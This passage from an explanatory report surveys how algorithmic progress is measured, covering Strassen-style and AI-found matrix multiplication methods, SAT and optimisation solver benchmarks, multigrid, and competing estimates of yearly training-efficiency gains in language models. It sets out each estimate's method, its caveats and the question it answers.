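Their formulas ignore constants, but this seems to matter little for most problems. For the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the step counts with constants, including them barely changed the gains. They name fast matrix multiplication as an important exception.

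### Fast matrix multiplication

The ordinary way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes n³ multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 2n³ operations. For 2 × 2 matrices, that means eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven, but with more additions. A program can treat a large matrix as a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and use the same method each time it multiplies two blocks. The number of multiplications then grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

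Strassen–Winograd, an improved version of Strassen's algorithm, multiplies two n × n matrices in about 6n^2.807 operations, according to *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026). This is fewer than the standard method's 2n³ when n exceeds about 300, and about half as many when n is 10,000.

A real chip gains less, because memory speed limits block additions. Each addition reads two blocks, writes one, and does only one operation per entry. The table estimates the effect of applying Strassen–Winograd once, with 15 block additions, to 10,000-row matrices on an H100. The estimates use the chip's peak matrix rates and memory bandwidth.

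| | FP64 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplication | 30 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Time saved by doing seven block products instead of eight | 3.7 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Time added by the block additions | 2.7 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Net effect | about 1 ms faster | about 0.4 ms slower |

Strassen's method saves 12.5% of the multiplications but only about 3% of the time in FP64. In FP16 it makes the program slower until the matrices have about 27,000 rows. Software that combines the additions with other steps would do better, but a chip gains less from the method the faster its matrix units are relative to its memory.

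Methods with lower exponents have had even less practical effect. The 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm and its successors have such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementations.

### Old software on new machines

A direct way to compare software and hardware progress is to run old and new programs on both old and new computers. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for the satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. For "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)", setting b and c to true works, whatever the value of a. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible settings, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

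Fichte and colleagues used two computers, a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. They chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and gave each solver 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average of three | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average of three | 94 | 191 |
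| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, while old software on the new computer solved 80. The two combinations tied at 124 when a problem counted as solved if any of the three solvers succeeded. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, though the software lead is small and depends on how solved problems are counted.

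The solvers gained very different amounts from the new hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer, 195, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern machines, in which case part of its software gain exists only on new hardware.

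Donald Knuth wrote a second set of solvers in a uniform style, which separates the effect of the method from that of the programming quality. The basic solver searches by trial and error and backs up at each dead end. It solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress did not help it. Another solver also works out which choices caused each dead end and adds a rule against repeating them. It solved 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

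The experiment doesn't measure how many times faster SAT solving became, because it counts problems solved within a time limit. It probably also understates the combined progress, since the new solvers on the new computer solved almost all the problems.

### Optimisation solvers from 2001 to 2020

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, when the quantity and all the limits on it are linear formulas. In a mixed-integer program, some variables have to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks a company buys. A solver typically starts by solving the problem without this requirement. If the answer is 2.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one case with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, and continues this way until it can prove which answer is best.

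Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the hardware and software gains separately:

| | Linear | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20× | 20× |
| Software | 9× | 50× |
| Total | 180× | 1,000× |
| Software gain per year | 12% | 22% |

The estimate of the hardware factor comes from running one old solver on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and a recent Intel i7. Across 33 linear programs, the i7 was 21 times as fast on average, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. A test with a different algorithm gave a factor of 20, which halved when the i7's other cores were busy.

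The software factor comes from running old and new solvers on the i7 and comparing the fastest old result for each problem with the fastest new one. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while most of the old ones could use only one, so the software gain includes some benefit from multicore processors, which PCs lacked in 2001.

The speedups also varied hugely between problems. On one mixed-integer problem, the old solver on the Pentium III worked through 28,354 cases in 32 hours. A new solver on the i7 needed only one case and finished in 2.7 seconds, about 44,000 times as fast. On another problem, nw04, the old and new software took roughly the same time on the same machine.

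The 50-fold average covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within 24 hours. In the newest test collection, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these 149.

Including the unsolved problems in the average would make the speed-up depend on the time limit. The average speed-up on this collection is 37-fold if the old solvers' time on each unsolved problem is counted as one hour, and 335-fold if it is counted as 24 hours. Koch and colleagues show that adding a penalty for unsolved problems can raise the average above 8,000-fold, so they report the 50-fold speed-up and the newly solvable problems separately.

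Earlier studies, which Koch and colleagues summarise, also found large software gains. Each compared two versions of the commercial solver CPLEX:

| Period | Type of problem | Average software gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | Linear | 2.3× | 23% |
| 1997–2002 | Mixed-integer | 12× | 64% |
| 1991–2007 | Mixed-integer | 68× | 30% |
| 2002–2012 | Mixed-integer | 4.7× | 17% |

The best-known estimate for linear programs comes from Robert Bixby, who led the studies in the first two rows. He estimated that machines and algorithms each became about 1,000 times as fast from roughly 1987 to 2001, so a problem that once took a year could be solved in about 30 seconds. According to 2017 slides from Gurobi, the solver company Bixby co-founded, a planning model with 1.6 million variables took 1.5 hours with the 1997 version of CPLEX and 59 seconds with the 2003 version. Linear programming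 algorithms have made little progress since 2004, according to the same slides.

Bixby found a much larger gain for mixed-integer programs. On 1,892 problems, software speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a factor of almost 700,000, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Koch and colleagues' 50-fold gain corresponds to a doubling only every three and a half years. One likely reason for the difference is that Bixby added up the solving times for all the problems, so the hardest ones dominate the result. Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby also ran the solver company Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. But he stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, which made the early solvers look faster than they were.

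Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* puts the historical speed-up of mixed-integer solving at a trillionfold, which is a billion times the total that Koch and colleagues found for 2001 to 2020. The two figures must cover different periods or use different kinds of average.

Theoretical guarantees are a poor guide to which linear programming method is fastest in practice. The ellipsoid method's running time is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with problem size, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has performed satisfactorily. Practical solvers often use the dual simplex method, which has no such guarantee.

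Many of the software gains since 2001 came from better engineering. Programmers made better use of the zeros that fill most of the data, simplified problems before solving them, and used more memory. In 2008, no solver could solve one particular linear program with 29 million variables. Solving it took 139 days in 2009 and, about a decade later, 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores.

New hardware doesn't always suit these solvers. Extra cores let a solver work on more cases at once, but the best new algorithms reduce the number of cases, which leaves less work to divide among the cores. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs in 2020. That has begun to change for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

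### The Poisson equation

Physicists use the Poisson equation to calculate quantities such as the electric potential around a set of charges. A computer divides space into a grid and solves for the value in each cell. A cube with *n* cells on each side has n³ unknown values.

Rüde, Willcox and colleagues (2016), in *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering*, follow the cost of this calculation from 1947 to 1974. The early method, a form of Gaussian elimination, takes about n⁷ operations. Multigrid, the method at the end of the period, takes about n³. The gain is therefore about n⁴:

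| Cells per side | Gain from n⁷ to n³ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 |
| 64 | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion |

A simple way to solve the equation is to update each cell repeatedly from its neighbours. This quickly removes errors that vary from one cell to the next, but errors that stretch across the whole cube shrink slowly. Multigrid transfers the remaining error to a grid with half as many cells per side, where long errors span fewer cells and are easier to remove. It then repeats the process on even coarser grids. Each grid has an eighth as many cells as the one before, so one pass over all of them takes at most 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7 times the work of a pass over the finest grid alone.

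Rüde and colleagues compare the gain at 64 cells per side, a factor of 17 million, with 24 doublings under Moore's law. They say that both happened over the same 27 years, but at the rate they use, a doubling every 18 months, 24 doublings take 36 years. For this problem, algorithms therefore probably improved more than hardware did over that period.

The entire gain came before 2000, and the exponent can't fall further, because just writing out the n³ answers takes n³ steps. Since 2000, researchers have extended multigrid to harder problems and to parallel computers. In one example from Rüde and colleagues, a multigrid solver simulated an animated character's clothing 6 to 8 times as fast as existing methods.

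### Are the well-measured problems typical?

The gains for solvers and the Poisson equation may overstate algorithmic progress in general. In a 2013 survey, *Algorithm Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace compared software and hardware gains in areas including chess, Go, physics simulation, SAT solving and mixed-integer programming. Hernandez and Brown quote Grace's conclusion that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

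Grace warned that these estimates are probably optimistic. People notice problems that are improving quickly, and the problems that are easiest to measure are also likely to improve fastest. Authors may also want to show progress. Some of the figures depend heavily on judgement. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much a program's rating rises when hardware speed doubles and credited the rest of the improvement to software, so any error in the hardware estimate changes the software share.

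Sherry and Thompson's survey supports the warning. They chose problems covered in textbooks, whether or not anyone had reported progress on them, and found little or no progress on almost half. Koch and colleagues add that solver companies tune their products to the public test problems, so results on those problems may overstate progress on others.

### Algorithms found by AI

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems found better ways to multiply matrices. Few of these discoveries make ordinary programs noticeably faster.

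AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and automatic tests select the best versions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the system searched for ways to multiply small matrices of 54 sizes. It matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method with 48 multiplications. Two rounds of Strassen's method take 49, and the ordinary method takes 64. Other researchers then found a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

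Saving one multiplication in 49 reduces the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792, but the first version for ordinary numbers needed many more additions. Dumas and colleagues cut its additions and other minor operations from 315 to 204. This brings the total to about 7.375n^2.792 operations, compared with 6n^2.807 for Strassen–Winograd. The new method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows, and one matrix of that size takes 8 terabytes in FP64.

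Dumas and colleagues also describe a version that converts the matrices into a different form first. If Strassen's method does the same, the crossover falls to roughly 4,500 rows, not counting the conversions. Even at 100,000 rows, the new method would save less than 5% of the operations. It is asymptotically faster but has little practical value so far.

Mathematicians have also tried to find the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known value from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the reduction came from a new optimisation method, and the rest came from improvements that AlphaEvolve made to it. For a 10,000-row matrix, the new value reduces n raised to the exponent by 0.15%, which would be too little to matter even if the multiplication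 method were practical.

An OpenAI model soon made a much larger improvement, lowering the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026), published in October, gives an explicit version. In a preprint dated 24 November, OpenAI claims to have proved that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent, although many mathematicians had expected the limit to be 2. The proof covers every field (a number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division), according to *OpenAI宣稱解開半世紀數學難題！矩陣乘法指數確定為2.25* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. A computer has checked only part of the proof, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

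If the proof is correct, it settles the theoretical question, but the algorithm's practical value depends on its constant factor. For a 10,000-row matrix, an algorithm that takes C × n^2.25 operations needs fewer than Strassen–Winograd only if C is below about 1,000. It would also have to move data efficiently to be faster on a real chip.

AlphaEvolve has had a more direct effect on kernels, the short routines that do most of the arithmetic on an AI chip. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that the system had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used to train its Gemini models. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the original training time. Because the multiplication itself is the same, the gain probably comes more from higher utilisation than from fewer operations.

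## Training efficiency in AI

Changes to the networks, the training procedure and the data have saved far more training time than AlphaEvolve's faster kernel. These savings are hard to measure because training, unlike sorting a list, has no set endpoint. A neural network usually gets a little better with more training, so researchers pick a level of performance and compare the training compute (the total FLOP in a training run) each method needs to reach it.

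### Compute-equivalent gain

> compute-equivalent gain = training compute with the old method ÷ training compute with the new method, at equal performance

Suppose an old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The compute-equivalent gain is 4. A developer who uses 10¹⁸ FLOP with the new method gets a model as good as the old method would produce with 4 × 10¹⁸, provided the gain is the same at that scale.

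The efficiency gain from a new training method often varies with the amount of compute used, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f(C). A run of the new method with C ÷ f(C) FLOP performs as well as a run of the old method with C FLOP. The gain is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C and scale-invariant if it doesn't, in which case one experiment of any size can measure it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm with a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵, where a test at the smaller size would miss almost all of the gain at the larger one.

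### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

In an early measurement of training efficiency, Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes over the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations, so it used only about 4 times less compute overall.

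Small choices in method affect the measured gain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the 44-fold gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how much the weights change at each step. This often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, although their final accuracy barely changed.

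The choice of target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses a stricter test, counting only the network's first guess. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, about the best any network could do, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of about 250,000 times in a year. Few networks reach such a high target, and a trend through a few recent points can be almost arbitrarily steep.

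### A regression over published language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly using results that other researchers had published. They fitted a formula to the models' losses on standard texts. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, published in year Y, a simplified version is:

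> loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The terms in brackets fall as models and datasets grow. The exponential terms fall with time, so a model published later has a lower loss than an older one of the same size. A computer finds the constants that best match the data, and comparing them gives the rate of progress. If one year lowers the second term as much as doubling the dataset would, methods have doubled the value of each token in that year. In general, the doubling time is (β ÷ b) × ln 2 years for data and (α ÷ a) × ln 2 years for parameters.

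Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training data (D), so the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency add. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, compute efficiency would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues found that training efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the slowest rate in that interval compounds to a gain of about 190 times and the fastest to about 17 million times. Their best-known figure, a gain of 22,000 times, extrapolates the trend from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often date it from 2012. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000 times. Doubling every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400 times over nine years and 20,000 times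 over ten, so the total also depends on how one counts the years.

The regression cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data, because both lower the loss of later models. It also has trouble separating the effects of better methods from those of larger budgets, because methods improved while budgets grew.

Parker Whitfill points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that the regression treats all models from the same date as equally well designed. If the developers with the best methods tend to use less data, small datasets look better than they are, and the fitted β is too low. The estimated rate of progress is b ÷ β, so progress then looks too fast.

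The fitted β is around 0.04, but experiments that keep the method fixed suggest a value about nine times as high. Whitfill's first estimate is therefore that the regression overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Because this correction applies to the growth rate, it is larger than dividing 22,000 by nine. A doubling every 8.4 months would become one every 6.3 years. If the best developers used more data than others, the regression would instead understate progress.

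### Separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the methods themselves accounted for the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much worse it performs. They ran these on a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, with 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
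|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A separate step size for each weight (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| A gated activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the step size | under 1.05 |

Researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from switching to an early transformer, gives a prediction that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. For four changes that developers made to transformers after 2017, the same method gives a predicted gain of 3.55 times, compared with a measured gain of 1.33 times.

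According to Gundlach and colleagues, the difference arises because removing one part from a modern network can make that part look more valuable than it was when developers added it. They compare this to a modern car with a Ford Model T engine, which might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. The size of the effect is uncertain. Curves fitted to many runs give the gains of 7.9 and 1.33, but comparing individual runs gives 5.9 and 2.7.

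Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the study takes rough figures from other papers. Designs with many sub-networks improve efficiency by a factor of about 2, better data by about 3, and better tokenization by about 1.6. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which is probably too high because separate gains do not fully multiply. The regression's estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

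### Gains that grow with scale

To see whether larger models gain more, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They assumed that no model can get below a loss of 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, and fitted a curve to the rest. For C FLOP of training compute:

> transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
>
> LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

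The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Reaching a loss of 5.3 takes 7.9 times as much compute with the LSTM as with the transformer, and reaching 4.4 takes 29 times as much. Setting the two loss formulas equal shows that this ratio grows in proportion to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in C.

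Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that the dataset should grow as fast as the model. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A model that follows the Chinchilla formula can match the loss of the Kaplan model with 3.7 times less compute.

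Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget that the study uses for 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

| Source | Gain | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| New balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, which corresponds to growth of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law with doubling every two years.

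The 3,360 figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, and the largest used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 budget. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total was 6,930 in an earlier version of the study. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

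Using a regression, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer brought a gain of only 7.2 times, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46. In their regression, switching to a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, so it cannot represent an advantage that grows with size. Some of that growing advantage may therefore appear in the regression as steady progress over time.

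*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that, in tests on small models, algorithmic changes expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Changes meant for large models made the smallest ones worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

### The choice of baseline

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used for comparison. If developers stopped inventing new methods and each year trained a larger version of the same transformer with many sub-networks, its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at about 2, so measured annual progress would be zero. Its gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because compute budgets grow about 4.1-fold a year and the LSTM falls further behind as size increases.

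Both rates are correct. The 63% rate measures how quickly the gap in training efficiency between LSTMs and newer methods is growing. It cannot show whether next year's methods will be better than this year's.

This matters for forecasts that assume algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case:

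> capability = min(A, T) × T

The usual formula for capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute, so capability keeps growing as A rises. In the alternative model, compute limits the benefit of better algorithms. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. Real algorithms probably fall somewhere between the two models, since some improvements help at any scale.

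### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Every entry uses eight H100 chips and the same dataset, so the gains cannot come from better hardware or data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or about 6.5-fold a year.

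Much of that gain came from catching up with existing research. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, and adapted techniques a factor of 3.0. Ideas invented during the contest contributed a factor of only 1.6, although one of them, an optimiser called Muon, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

Progress looks slower when measured from the original training of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose small version has about the same size. METR cites two analyses that estimate that FLOP efficiency grew by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. One of them, Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives a factor of 1.61, equivalent to doubling about every 17 months. This is much faster than the doubling every 6.3 years that Whitfill's full correction would imply, so that correction is probably too large.

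Gundlach also estimates that nearly all of the contest's speed-up came from needing fewer operations, while faster software and higher utilisation contributed a factor of only about 1.1. However, the contest's starting code was already well optimised. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold total speed-up since 2019 on fixed hardware, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and faster software.

The rate of 1.61 times a year is close to the 1.58 that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. But for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8 times. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun's tricks work only at this scale and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

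METR (2026) estimates from interviews with two frequent contributors to the contest that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or around $2,500 in labour. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 69 such improvements and cost roughly $170,000 in labour. These figures are very uncertain because contributors did not record their hours.

### Better data or better algorithms?

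In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that separates the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published model recipe, which covers the network's design and training procedure. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

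| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The total for both is the yearly rate compounded over six years. Here too, it is well below the product of the separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, which would be 44. Patel and Han nevertheless call the effects of data and model recipes mostly independent, because adding one effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores at one budget. Both findings can be true, since effects that add up in test scores don't have to multiply in compute savings.

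Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, benefits that a small experiment doesn't measure. Filtered data may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. Strict filtering can even hurt large models, because it leaves so little text that they must be trained on it many times.

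The tests also favour some datasets. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, possibly because the tests consist mainly of ordinary English. Programming tests might have reversed that result. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget despite doing better at smaller ones, which suggests the scores are noisy. Patel and Han tuned only a few training settings, so they consider the gains from model recipes more uncertain than their error bars show.

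In an analysis of speedruns, Gundlach gives more weight to how developers use data than to its quality. Andrej Karpathy matched the small GPT-2's score on one test with fewer than 10 billion training tokens, compared with an estimated 100 billion for the original. But the original was probably trained on the same text about ten times, while Karpathy's model was trained on newer text only once. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, made training two to four times as efficient over the period. The rest came from using more text and repeating it less, which could equally count as an algorithmic gain.

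Synthetic data (text written by an AI model) and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, complicate the dispute further. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain is over 30-fold, but this excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so a developer who had to train both would save nothing. Patel and Han did not test either technique.

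### Why some estimates are much higher

Estimates based on recent commercial models tend to be higher than those from small experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in the same way at several sizes, capability rose on average by 0.168 points whenever compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Among the leading models, capability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. A year of progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

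This figure depends heavily on how much capability a model gains from extra compute. Estimates based on the two older Llama families are 4 and 5 times a year, but the estimate based on the Llama 3.1 family is 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale.

Aaron Scher's "catch-up" estimate is higher still, at a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The analyst picks a level of capability, finds the models that reach it with less and less compute, and fits a line through them. According to Epoch AI, Scher's median is a factor of 16 a year and his overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

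Ho's review criticises this method because each line is usually based on only a few models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Distilled models and models tuned to do well on tests can also make the compute fall faster than methods improve. Even so, Ho's own best guess is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike most small experiments, this estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions.

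*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes such fast rates. It cites nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for 1/600 of the cost. Gundlach estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10, which leaves a factor of 60 over roughly seven years, or only 1.8 times a year. But GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards, so this comparison cannot rule out faster progress at larger scales or in newer abilities such as reasoning.

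A regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 helps explain the disagreement. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) split differences in test scores into the effects of compute, release date, developer and individual model. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

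The same data can produce a much higher estimate of efficiency gains. Among major developers, the least compute any model used to score 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. This method selects unusually efficient developers and models because it considers only the successful model that used the least compute. Even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

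The best models improved mainly because their developers used more compute to train them. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Better methods mattered more for small models that matched the performance of older, larger ones.

### The cost of running a model

A developer pays to train a model once, but running it costs money every time someone uses it. A small model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends takes more compute to train than a larger model that performs equally well, but it is cheaper to run. Training efficiency and running costs can therefore improve at different rates.

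In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of the fall came from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware. To remove these effects, they looked only at models with freely available weights, which many companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain, from better algorithms, was about 3-fold a year.

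*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that training efficiency on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, improved by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It estimates that hardware improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

The price of running frontier models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and generated more text while reasoning.

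### Which question each estimate answers

| Estimate | Gain per year | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | How much less compute does it take to match a 2012 image classifier? |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 regression | 2.7 | How much compute is a later publication date worth, averaged over many language models? |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 2.1 | How much more compute would an LSTM need to match a current design at the budgets of each year? |
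| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6 | How many fewer operations does it take to train a small GPT-2, with the newer runs all using the same data? |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | How much less compute do newer public data and recipes need for the same score on easy tests? |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 | How much did progress shared by all developers reduce the compute for a given test score? |
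| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | How much compute is a year of progress worth among leading models, including some post-training? |
| Scher's catch-up estimate | 16 to 60 | How fast does the least compute needed to match an existing model fall? |
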